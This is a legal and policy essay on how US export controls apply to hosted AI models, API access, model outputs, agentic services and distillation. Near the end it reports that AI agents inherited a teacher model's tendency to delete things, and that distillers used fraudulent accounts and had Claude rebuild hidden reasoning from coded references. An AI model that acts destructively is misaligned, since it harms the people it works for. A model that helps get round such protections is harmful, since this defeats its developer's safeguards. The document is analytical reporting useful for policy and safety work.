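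In the second opinion, from January 2011, BIS said that cloud companies don't need deemed-export licenses for foreign IT administrators who maintain their systems and may see customers' controlled files. According to the engineering professor Villasenor (2011), in *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing*, BIS repeated that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR and reasoned that because the provider is not an "exporter", it can't make a deemed export when an administrator monitors "user-generated technology".

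This is the least convincing of the three. Clif Burns objected in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) that a company needn't be an exporter in the ordinary sense to make a deemed export. Letting a foreign national see controlled technology is enough, which is why the export is called "deemed". Villasenor noted that the administrator might still have received controlled technology inside the United States. If the provider was not responsible and the administrator could not export information to himself, only the customer could be responsible, and the customer's contract probably didn't mention the nationality of the provider's staff.

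The 2016 rule on passwords partly closed this gap, since an administrator who uses a password to open a customer's file might now be the responsible party. The opinion covers only "user-generated technology", so it protects a cloud company whose foreign administrator sees a customer's chip design, but not an AI company whose foreign engineer handles the company's own weights.

The third opinion comes closest to the case of an AI model. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the inquirer described a shop where customers use a program in the cloud, "including all its features and functions", without downloading it, and asked whether the 2009 reasoning applied. The inquirer also asked about certain encryption programs that a company needed a license to send to government users outside a list of favored countries, and whether it would need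 a license to let those users use the programs online.

BIS found that if the program was on a server in the United States, there was "no export of software" and therefore no basis for requiring a license. The foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. BIS also said that a company could use a License Exception to send the encryption program to a private firm in most countries, for use in a cloud service there. A foreign government's online use of the program would then not cause a reexport.

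BIS thus conceded that a foreign government could make full use of a program that the company would have needed a license to send it. By the same reasoning, an AI company that installs its model's weights in Montreal exports them when it sends the file, but not again each time someone in Toronto types a prompt.

BIS wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context" but did not explain when. It most likely meant that the processed data might itself be controlled technology. BIS also did not discuss foreign persons inside the United States, so the man in Ohio has to rely on the definition of release.

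It also did not discuss keys. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS's past position was that hosting software for foreign users is not an export as long as they can't download it and receive no code, software license key or controlled technology. An API key lets a customer use software, but it probably isn't a license key, because a license key usually unlocks a copy the customer already has. Even if an official called it one, the key would need an export license only if the product did. The password rule fits even less well, because an API key doesn't let the user decrypt the weights.

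### Why companies relied on letters

DeButts (2014) wrote that the third opinion completed the explanation of how companies could provide online software and storage to customers abroad without export authorization. A firm with a million foreign subscribers could hardly have checked its software's classification against each user's country at every login. The opinion let the industry grow quickly without treating each customer interaction as a potential export, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). By January 2026, cloud companies had based their compliance systems on this understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

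The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) encouraged reliance on the three letters by posting them on its website under *Advisory Opinions*, a list of opinions it selected because they might be of general interest. Mayer Brown found all three still posted at the end of June 2026.

Even so, an advisory opinion is a letter to one inquirer about the facts they described. A division director signed the 2009 and 2014 letters, and each is only a few pages long. As Latham & Watkins note, BIS never intended the three letters as a comprehensive set of rules, and they concern cloud providers' duties, not their customers'. BIS could presumably withdraw a letter by writing another one, but it has to publish new text in the Federal Register to change the definition of export, even if that text takes effect the same day.

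Exporters noticed this difference during the 2016 revision, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to move a set of questions and answers about technology and software from the regulations to its website. Thirty commenters opposed the move. Some argued that the answers would carry less weight there and that BIS could more easily change its interpretation without a rulemaking. BIS moved them anyway, replying that nobody had identified any substantive provision that the regulations would lose. This put the questions and answers outside the regulations, where the cloud opinions had always been.

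The 2016 rule gives companies something firmer to rely on than the letters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was updating its definitions partly to deal with cloud computing, and it could have made remote use an export but did not. When two commenters asked about services, BIS replied that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) "do not control services as such", apart from the weapons rule and a ban on servicing items involved in a violation. It contrasted this with the State Department's arms regulations, which do control some services. A company defending its API would be wise to argue from the regulation first and use the letters to show that BIS had long read it the same way. BIS could still try to change its reading, though a court might ask why it had done so after a whole industry had taken its advice.

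BIS narrowed the effect of the 2009 opinion in November 2026, but only for computing power.

### Is access a release?

The government's best argument would start with the purpose of the controls, which is to restrict dangerous items because of what foreigners could do with them. An API user can do most of what an owner can. In Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*, Burns observed that a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it as if it were on his own hard drive, apart from a slight lag. He called BIS's view of software exports "literalist". With a large AI model, the remote user may even be better off than someone with a copy, since the provider also supplies the expensive chips.

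The advocate could also find some support in the wording. Release includes inspection by means other than sight, and someone who sends a model thousands of carefully chosen prompts and studies the replies is arguably inspecting it. The replies may reveal the limits of its abilities or the provider's hidden instructions, or provide enough data to train another model to imitate it (distillation). The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that Commerce will argue that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release. The definition of a deemed export also covers "otherwise transferring" technology. One commenter found that phrase confusing in 2015, but the Bureau of Industry and Security kept it, explaining that releases are a subset of transfers. This implies that some transfers are not releases, and the advocate could argue that letting someone use a model is one of them.

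The best reply is that an inspection has to reveal technology or source code, and the man in Ohio learns only that the model can find security holes, which would not help him build such a model. BIS nearly put this distinction in the regulations in 2015, when it proposed excluding "information on basic function or purpose of an item" from the definition of technology. It dropped the exclusion because the phrase was too vague and other provisions already covered the substance.

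For ordinary use, this reply seems close to conclusive. The argument from purpose is a good reason to want a different rule, but it doesn't change what "reveals" means, and accepting it would turn foreign use of almost any American online program into a potential release. BIS knew in 2014 that cloud customers got every function of the software and still found no export. The argument can't rely on "otherwise transferring" either, because that phrase can refer to more ordinary acts, such as handing a foreign colleague a drive full of source code that he hasn't yet opened. The reply is weaker when a user systematically extracts information about how the model works, because that user might obtain technology.

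The essay's other reply is that BIS has said potential access is not a release. This defeats any claim that opening an account is a release, or that a provider has released a model because some user might one day extract something from it. But BIS was thinking of people who could open a file and hadn't. API customers do use the model, so the government could say that their access is actual. The company would then have to rely on the first reply and show that actual use reveals nothing controlled. The BIS statement still helps companies work out when a release could have happened, since there can't be one before someone has learned something.

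The essay also compares API access to object code, which is excluded from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it towards the source code. It argues that if the possibility of laborious reverse engineering doesn't make handing over object code a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make API access one.

This is a strong argument for the man in Ohio, perhaps stronger than it appears in the essay. An employee with the object code has the whole program. He can take it apart at leisure, run it offline and keep it after he leaves the company. An API user can do none of this, so it would be odd to treat the API user more strictly.

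The analogy helps much less in the case of the woman in Toronto, because the exclusion covers only deemed exports. Her provider has to rely on the simpler argument that it has sent her no program in any form, which is what BIS said in 2014. The two kinds of copying also differ in practice. If distillation became much cheaper and more reliable than reverse engineering, BIS would have a reasonable case for treating them differently. But it would need a new rule to do so, because the present exclusion doesn't depend on how hard reverse engineering is.

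Under the existing text, the government's most defensible position is that a release may occur when a foreign person extracts technology about the model through its answers, just as one might occur when a foreign employee recovers controlled source code from a compiled program. That would not justify requiring every foreign user to get a license in advance. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS express power over remote access. The bill suggests that BIS lacks this power now, although legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has.

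### Knowledge without capability, and capability without knowledge

The difficulty comes from officials treating the spread of knowledge as the spread of capability, which was reasonable for most of the history of export controls. A country that wanted jet engines had to acquire some or learn to make them. Controls on shipments dealt with the first route, and controls on technology dealt with the second. Knowing how to make an engine was not quite the same as being able to make one, but the difference was small for a country with factories and engineers.

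The woman in Toronto can now find security holes that she could not have found by herself, but she knows no more than before about how to build a model that finds them. The provider has made no release to her. By contrast, an engineer who has read all of a laboratory's training code may understand the model very well, but she can't train one without data and thousands of chips. If she is a foreign person, the laboratory has still made a release to her.

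Another difference is that the engineer keeps what she has learned, while the woman in Toronto needs the provider's help every time. If the provider discovers that she is breaking into banks, it can close her account. That won't undo the break-ins, but the provider will no longer be assisting with the next one. A rule for hosted models could therefore set conditions on accounts or particular requests. The definitions of export and release don't provide a basis for such a rule, because she can use the model a hundred times a day without receiving it or learning how it works.

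## Answers and actions that may be controlled in themselves

The woman in Toronto receives the model's answers but not the model itself. If an answer contains information that the control list covers, the provider may need a license to send it to her, even if the model isn't on the list. An engineer in Ohio might likewise need a license to email her the same information.

Rozenshtein raised this possibility in connection with the June 2026 order. The EAR's definition of technology covers information necessary to develop or use an item, which could be equipment or software for conducting cyberattacks, so it "arguably" extends to a model's instructions for making or operating such a tool. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* had already made the argument more broadly and confidently in late 2025. It argued that whether information counts as technology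 depends on what the information is for, not on whether a person or a model wrote it. For example, plans for a missile guidance system would be equally useful to a foreign government whether they came from a chat window or a leaked file.

The main objection to treating access as a release is that the user learns nothing about how the model works. This theory avoids that objection because the user does read the answer. Sending the answer to Toronto is an ordinary export, and sending it to the Canadian in Ohio is a deemed export to Canada because it is a written exchange that reveals whatever technology the answer contains. Even the Harvard Law Review essay, which is skeptical of the June order, accepts that an answer is "obviously released" to the user.

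### Which answers count

The control list often covers only "required" technology, which in BIS's 400 MHz example means methods D and E. A model could teach a foreign factory methods A, B and C, saving it years of trial and error, without sending anything covered by the control list entry. Explaining method D could need a license, even if the explanation were only one sentence long.

Textbooks and manuals are likely to describe the first three methods, but companies tend to keep the last two secret, so the public text used to train a model may not include them. The model might still derive method D, and its answer would be "required" technology even though the provider never had the secret.

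Whether a model's answer needs a license may depend on whether the answer is correct, which the provider often can't check. If the model invents a method that doesn't work, the information isn't responsible for reaching any level of performance, so it is hard to see how it could be "required".

Some evidence suggests that models can produce controlled information. The Law Reform Institute, a policy organization, tested models from four leading American developers on several categories of military items, according to Just Security. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get around safeguards. A specialist who had done classification work for the State Department helped assess the answers. Every model produced information that would probably be controlled in at least one category. But nobody built anything to check the answers, and the tests did not measure how often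 models produce such information. The testers also applied the arms-export rules, not the EAR. Models have become much more capable since then.

The theory is harder to apply to cyberattacks, which were the government's stated worry in June 2026. A list of flaws in a bank's software is information about that software, which is probably EAR99. A list-based control would apply only if the answer were also information required for some listed product, such as an attack tool. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the order did not identify which controlled items the models' answers would help anyone make.

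An answer that no entry covers can still need a license because of how it will be used. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the EAR have for more than 30 years restricted exports of even the most ordinary items if the exporter knows the items will help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or certain missiles. So the lessons in methods A, B and C could need a license if the provider knew the factory was making missiles for a country the rule covers.

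### Published information and new combinations

When a model repeats a public web page, it sends the user published information, which is outside the EAR. Just Security gives three reasons why this exclusion doesn't resolve most of the problem, even though developers train their models largely on public text: models can produce information that none of their sources contains, some training data may never have met the legal test for publication, and writing an answer for one user does not publish it.

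The first reason matters most. If a model arrives at method D by combining three open papers in a way that none of them suggests, the method is unpublished even though every fact behind it is published, and a government lawyer could fairly call it new information. That argument is much weaker if the model has only collected and organized what a good librarian could have found. BIS has not explained how original an answer must be. A provider relying on the exclusion may also have to search an enormous body of text to show that the information was already public.

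Providers have a reasonable objection to the third reason. BIS treats a subscription open to anyone as a way of publishing, so if every subscriber who asks a question gets the same explanation, it is in practice available to the public. The argument seems persuasive for stock answers to common questions, but it doesn't work for an answer that depends on a long conversation about one user's factory, since no other subscriber is likely to get it.

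### Who exports an answer

An exporter must be in the United States, so a user abroad can't be one. The exporter must also have authority from the principal party "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". Just Security concludes that the exporter is the company that runs the model, at least when that company also developed it. The company decides who gets access and what safeguards to use, even if its control over individual answers is imperfect.

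This conclusion is sensible but less secure than the article suggests. The article doesn't discuss BIS's 2009 cloud letter, under which a provider usually isn't the exporter of results that a customer downloads. A provider could argue that an AI's answer is one of these results, although the customers in that letter were running their own programs.

If a startup in Ohio builds a tutoring app on another company's model and sells it in Brazil, the startup chooses the customers while the model's developer controls most of the safeguards. Either could say that the other determined what went to Brazil. Who determined what was sent matters less for deemed exports, because a person can release technology to a foreign colleague without being an exporter in the ordinary sense.

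Just Security adds that civil liability for export violations is strict, so a provider could be liable for an answer that none of its employees had seen. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt designed to defeat the model's safeguards, would not automatically excuse the provider. Providers might cite BIS's example of a hacker who steals technology from a company's database, in which BIS holds the hacker responsible and not the company. The comparison is imperfect because a model, unlike a database, composes the answer and sends it to the user on request.

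A provider may be liable for technology on the list even if it knows nothing about the answer or the user, whereas it usually needs a license for anything else only if it knows something about the use or the recipient.

### Classifying answers nobody has written yet

An engineer who wants to send a drawing to Germany can first ask a lawyer to classify it. Classification can take an expert hours, and it doesn't settle whether a license is required, because that also depends on the recipient. Just Security gives the example of a transfer that may need no license for a Canadian in Canada, may fall under the deemed-export rule for a South African in the United States, and may be prohibited for a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about both their nationality and their location.

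A provider has to make this decision in seconds, for text that did not exist when the user signed up. Suppose, for illustration, that it sends a billion answers a day and that one in a million, or 1,000, contain controlled technology. A filter that catches 99 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will stop 990 and let 10 through, and ten violations a day would still be a lot under strict liability. It will also stop about 10 million harmless answers, so only about one flagged answer in 10,000 will contain controlled technology. Any filter for something this rare will have the same difficulty.

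Just Security describes the resulting choice as a trilemma. Providers can't reliably classify each answer, can't refuse every question in the fields the rules cover without ruining the product, and can't safely ignore the law. The article recommends stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones elsewhere, allowing somewhat for what foreign models can already do. That seems better than demanding perfect compliance, but the agencies would have to say which answers worry them most. Neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance when the article appeared.

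Because future answers are hard to classify, the government also can't easily use the theory to justify a license requirement for the whole model. The export takes place only when the provider sends a controlled answer. The Harvard Law Review essay compares answers the model hasn't yet written to the "potential access" that BIS has said is not a release. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to justify a ban on all foreign use as a preventive measure, on the grounds that the provider's filters don't work well enough to stop the dangerous answers.

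That is a sensible policy argument for suspending a service, but it turns a rule about particular information into a rule about access. A BIS letter requiring a license for specified categories of answers would fit the theory much better. The provider would then have to build filters for those categories, and the dispute would be about how well the filters worked.

### The arms-export rules

The theory is stronger for weapons. The State Department controls military items under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). It calls the items on its US Munitions List "defense articles" and the information about them "technical data". *Technical data*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines the term to include information "required" for work such as designing, producing, operating or repairing a defense article, and software directly related to one.

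Unlike the EAR's definition of "required", this text is not limited to information "peculiarly responsible" for a given level of performance. A lesson in method A might therefore count if the product in BIS's example were a missile component. The State Department does exclude general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach, as well as basic marketing information about what an article does.

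Information in the public domain is also outside the ITAR's licensing rules for technical data, as the eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* confirms. But the State Department treats information as public only if it is available through certain channels, such as bookstores and public libraries, so some web pages that meet BIS's test may not meet the State Department's. A model is unlikely to contain a record of which channel each fact came from.

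The State Department's license requirement is also much broader. It covers virtually any export of technical data to a foreign person, while BIS lets much technology go to allies without a license. An answer about a controlled civilian machine tool might go to Toronto without a license, but one about a missile component would probably need authorization unless an exemption applied.

This already causes trouble for AI companies' safety work. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators try to get it to produce dangerous information and record the results. Many of the best specialists are foreign. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that showing these results to a British colleague in California can be a deemed export. The EAR often require no license for biological technology going to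 the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons. The ITAR have exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these exclude controlled information on biological agents.

Getting a license can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their evaluations in weeks. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for general authorizations that would let companies test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying for a license each time. Khawam and Schnabel work at the Law Reform Institute, which ran the tests that Just Security describes, so the two articles don't independently support the theory. But OpenAI's request suggests that at least one large developer takes the problem seriously.

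Bloomfield and colleagues see one benefit in the present law. A company that could be liable for its model's answers has a reason to find out what the model will say. That is true, but thorough testing also creates a record of what the company knew when it released the model, which discourages testing. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend an exemption for good-faith testing under both sets of rules, which would remove some of that discouragement.

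Ordinary employees pose a similar problem, because a laboratory's internal versions of a model may have fewer safeguards and greater abilities. Just Security recommends the technology control plans that universities and defense companies already use, which involve screening staff, logging what they do and restricting digital access. These plans are practical for a few thousand employees whom the company has interviewed, but they would be much harder to apply to the public.

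### When the user gets only a result

The theory about answers is less useful for agents, because an agent can do skilled work and send back almost nothing. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run used about $50 of computing power, though the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

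Suppose the woman in Toronto asks an agent in Virginia to find out whether an outsider could get into her company's network. After several hours it replies that one could. She has learned a fact about her network but nothing about how to build, operate or repair anything, so the reply probably does not count as technology. If she asks for a report explaining how the agent got in, someone may have to classify the report. If she asks for a program the agent wrote for the job, the provider exports software when it sends her the file.

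The agent may also export things that the user never sees. If it copies a program from Virginia to a server in Frankfurt, software has left the United States. The program will usually be EAR99 and need no license. But if a list entry covers it, the copying could be a violation even if the user received only a one-word reply. It would then be unclear who determined the export, since the provider's model generated the copying step to meet a goal the user set.

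An analysis can be even harder to classify. Suppose a foreign engineer uploads 1,000 designs for a fin and asks which will survive the greatest stress. The agent simulates all of them and replies "417". That answer could save months of laboratory work, yet it means nothing to anyone without the engineer's files. The provider has contributed the work of testing the designs. The number is arguably information necessary to develop the fin, but calling it that would be an awkward use of a definition written for blueprints and manuals, and would overlook the testing.

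### "Support" by US persons

Two existing controls deal with work of this kind directly. The first is § 744.6 of the EAR, the weapons rule that BIS mentioned in its 2009 cloud letter. Its current text, in the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, prohibits unlicensed "support" for certain activities:

- work on nuclear explosive devices in most countries outside a listed group, or on missiles in specified countries
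- work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or on certain plants for making chemical-weapon ingredients
- military-intelligence uses or users in China, Russia and several other countries

Support includes performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" one of these activities. The present wording covers less direct help than the rule as BIS described it in 2009, when it said the rule covered services that the American knew would "directly assist" such work. BIS's 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls*, notes that the rule applies even if the assistance involves nothing subject to the EAR.

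CSET explains that "US person" here includes American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. The Canadian in Ohio, who is a foreign person when he receives technology, is therefore a US person when he helps someone else build a weapon.

A hosted model's work could qualify fairly easily. If the fin belongs to a missile in a country the rule covers, and the provider knows this, running the simulations is a service that may benefit the missile's development. The text doesn't appear to require that a human employee do the work. The reply "417" doesn't need to be technology. It also wouldn't matter if the agent had used only published methods, because § 744.6 excludes published information for some chip-related activities but not for these. No License Exception is available for the weapons uses. BIS will deny a license application if the help would make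 a "material contribution" to the weapon, and it will review applications involving military intelligence with a presumption of denial.

Most cases will depend on what the provider knows, and BIS expects companies to resolve warning signs before they go ahead. If an automated filter marks the engineer's account as likely missile work but no employee reads the alert, it is unclear whether the company "knows". One unread alert seems like weak evidence, but 50 alerts about the same account would look much more like deliberate avoidance. The rule could give companies a reason not to monitor their users, although a company that designed its system to avoid finding out would be taking a considerable risk.

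BIS can remove this uncertainty by notifying a company that an activity "could involve" support for one of the listed uses or users. The company then needs a license, whether or not it knew of any such support. BIS used this power in October 2022 to restrict Americans' help for advanced chipmaking in China, and in May 2025 it warned that training AI models for some foreign customers could also require a license. A notice to an AI company could cover an agent's work for named customers without any need to identify an export. The notice would still have to concern a listed use or user, so it would be a poor basis for blocking every foreign subscriber.

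CSET argues that the rule raises no problem of prior restraint under the First Amendment because it controls what Americans do, not the information they release. This is plausible for an agent that runs simulations or operates a network, but seems too confident for a model that only answers questions, because its service consists of writing. It is also unclear whether a US safety researcher who asks a model about biological weapons is assisting in weapons design. Bloomfield and colleagues think good-faith testing should not count, but they want BIS to say so explicitly.

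The list leaves out most of what foreign governments might do with an agent, such as an army's ordinary planning or surveillance by a civilian police force. In December 2022 Congress extended BIS's power over US persons' activities from foreign military-intelligence services to foreign military, security and intelligence services generally. In July 2024 BIS proposed to use this power to control support for military users, military production and intelligence agencies, but the regulation in force in August 2026 still covered only military intelligence. BIS therefore seems to have unused authority over some AI services to foreign governments, and it could use that authority without calling those services exports.

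### Defense services

The ITAR also control work itself. The eCFR's *Defense service* defines a defense service to include assisting foreign persons, in the United States or abroad, with work on a defense article, from design and production to use and destruction. It also includes training foreign military forces and furnishing technical data. The definition does not require the American providing the service to know that the product is a defense article.

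If the fin is for a missile on the US Munitions List, choosing the best design looks like assistance in its development. The provider would then have furnished a defense service, even if "417" isn't technical data. This would be true even if the engineer worked for a friendly government, whereas § 744.6 restricts missile support only for certain countries. CSET reaches a similar conclusion about an American who uses an AI system to help a foreigner develop a better weapon.

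That example is easier than the case of a hosted agent because a person deliberately gives the help. The agent's provider could argue that it only supplied a general tool, which the engineer used to help himself. That argument is good for a word processor or a rented server, but it gets weaker as the agent does more of the engineering, particularly if the provider has tailored it for weapons designers. The definition does not specify how much the provider must contribute, and it would be hard to defend holding a provider liable every time a foreign engineer conceals what he is working on.

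Brown University's faculty guidance, *Defense Services*, warns that training a foreign military unit can count as a defense service even when the training uses public-domain research. A chatbot that gives a foreign soldier a standard lesson in radio maintenance might therefore raise an ITAR question that the same lesson for a civilian student would not.

In July 2024, the State Department proposed to clarify and widen the rule. Its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) said that the existing definition of a defense service covers cyber services that disable or degrade defense articles, and proposed to name those activities expressly. An AI agent that disabled an air-defense radar for a foreign customer could therefore be performing a defense service, even if the customer learned only that the radar was off.

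The department also proposed to cover paid intelligence assistance to foreign governments and forces, including analysis, whether or not it involved a defense article. An AI agent that analyzed intercepted messages for a paying foreign ministry would closely fit that description. The proposal excluded information technology that supports ordinary business activities, such as cloud infrastructure and online software, so it would probably not cover the same ministry's use of a chatbot to draft office memos. The department asked for comments on whether payment was the right test. It is a doubtful test for AI because some providers offer capable models for free, although the department intended "compensation" to include favors and other non-monetary benefits.

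Officials expected few organizations to apply for licenses. That was reasonable when intelligence assistance meant hiring experienced analysts, but it would be much less reasonable if any foreign agency could buy the analysis by subscription. The old definition was still in force in June 2026.

Both controls depend heavily on the customer and the purpose. If the woman in Toronto has an agent test a retailer's network, neither is likely to apply. If the client is a Russian military-intelligence unit and the provider knows it, § 744.6 requires a license. Finding weaknesses in a fighter aircraft's software for a friendly air force is probably a defense service. If she uses the agent to break into a bank for money, neither control applies, because a bank's network is not a defense article and theft is not one of the uses listed in § 744.6. The authorities would have to rely on laws against hacking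 and fraud.

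## Copying a model's abilities through its answers

A customer can also use a model's answers to train another model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. AI laboratories routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but they object when competitors distill those models without permission.

To copy an ability from a stronger model (the teacher) to a new one (the student), the student's developer first chooses prompts that require that ability, such as requests to fix bugs in large programs. The developer sends these to the teacher, saves the good answers, and trains the student to predict each saved answer one token at a time. If the student assigns probability p to the next token in the saved answer, the penalty is −ln p, and training adjusts the student's weights to lower the average penalty. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5, for example, cuts the penalty from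 about 2.3 to 0.7. Finally, the developer tests the student on new tasks to see whether it has learned the ability or only memorized the saved answers.

The set of answers collected can be fairly small. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation.

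A teacher model can also help train a student model by grading its answers instead of supplying them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had Claude grade answers against a rubric. A developer can use such grades to reward the student's better answers. One grade contains almost no information, but a very large number of them can shape a model.

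### What the student acquires

The student learns to behave like the teacher on tasks similar to the prompts. It doesn't receive the teacher's weights, architecture or training code, and its developer still needs a base model and enough chips to train it.

Anthropic has found that distillation can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects (*Threat intelligence report September 2026*, 2026). If so, a provider could block every answer containing controlled technology and still pass on a dangerous ability.

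Student models can also pick up unsafe behavior from their teachers. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) measured how often students copied a teacher's tendency to delete things. When the teacher and student were the same size, the student's rate was 35.5 percent, against a baseline of 1.2 percent, although individual training runs ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 percent. Anthropic says the teacher's safeguards don't transfer. This is presumably because the answers a distiller chooses to keep contain few refusals.

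*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that a teacher model may also reproduce some of its developer's private training data, which then passes to the student model. This is the only case in which the answers contain something the developer has kept secret in the ordinary sense.

### How much ability transfers

The most valuable material is often the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on traces from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 0.76 percent before training, 3.43 percent after training on questions and answers alone, and between 51.75 and 54.78 percent after training with the traces. Part of that gain may come from learning to set out an answer properly, because the starting score was so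 low. The traces helped much less on the harder MATH test, where the model scored 11.25 percent with answers alone and between 12.09 and 16.33 percent with traces.

Anthropic's own test used a much stronger student model. It scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, after training on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8, and 71.8 percent after training on summaries of that reasoning, according to 许's Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lowered the student's score by 8.6 points but still left a capable model.

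A distiller may be able to recover part of that loss by guessing the reasoning. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) used a separate model to write plausible reasoning for the answers of GPT-5.6-Luna, whose real reasoning is hidden. Student models trained on the answers and the invented reasoning scored 8.93 points higher on GSM8K and 6.40 points higher on another mathematics test than those trained on the answers alone.

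The student can also learn from advice. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student with 9 billion parameters consulted a closed model while practicing and was then trained on its own scored attempts. It reached 59.8 on the study's main test without the adviser. A version trained to imitate the adviser's responses reached 55.4, and one trained only on its own unaided successes reached 52.1. On outside tests of coding agents, the advised student scored 30.3, against 30.6 for a larger open model of the same generation. The gain is substantial, but the larger model was not the adviser, so the result doesn't show that the student had caught up with its adviser.

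### The reported campaigns

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. In February 2026 it told a House committee that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around OpenAI's defenses, according to Taipei Times (2026).

Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

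On June 10, in a letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5 (eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* has the details). Anthropic's September report gave much larger totals:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
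|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one proxy network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no figure given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

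Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts from resellers, and MiniMax of setting up a shell company to resell access to American models and collect the exchanges.

Claude's API returns a coded reference to its reasoning in place of the full text. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning in new sessions. Both companies also secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic says is likely affiliated with the Chinese military, was analyzing surveillance footage of a particular person and apparently thought the model was Moonshot's Kimi.

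The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the state-run Global Times by June 25. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that in September China's Commerce Ministry called the US government's allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique.

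Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls. Still, its accounts are specific and have some official support. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 8, 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness.

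The agencies' advisory is less careful in places. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025. It also lists GPT-oss-20b among those Moonshot used, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to download.

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much worse the Chinese models would have been without them.

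### Why the release test misses accumulation

Anthropic gives an example of a prompt similar to those it saw in bulk. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many honest customers might send the same prompt and might get back a page about a shop's sales. Ten thousand such pages could help train a rival model, even though none of them would need an export license.

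Even taken together, the pages are not a release of technology about Claude, because they don't explain how Anthropic built it. Someone who copied a controlled blueprint one line a day would receive part of the blueprint each time, whereas a distiller never receives any part of the model and instead builds a different one that behaves similarly.

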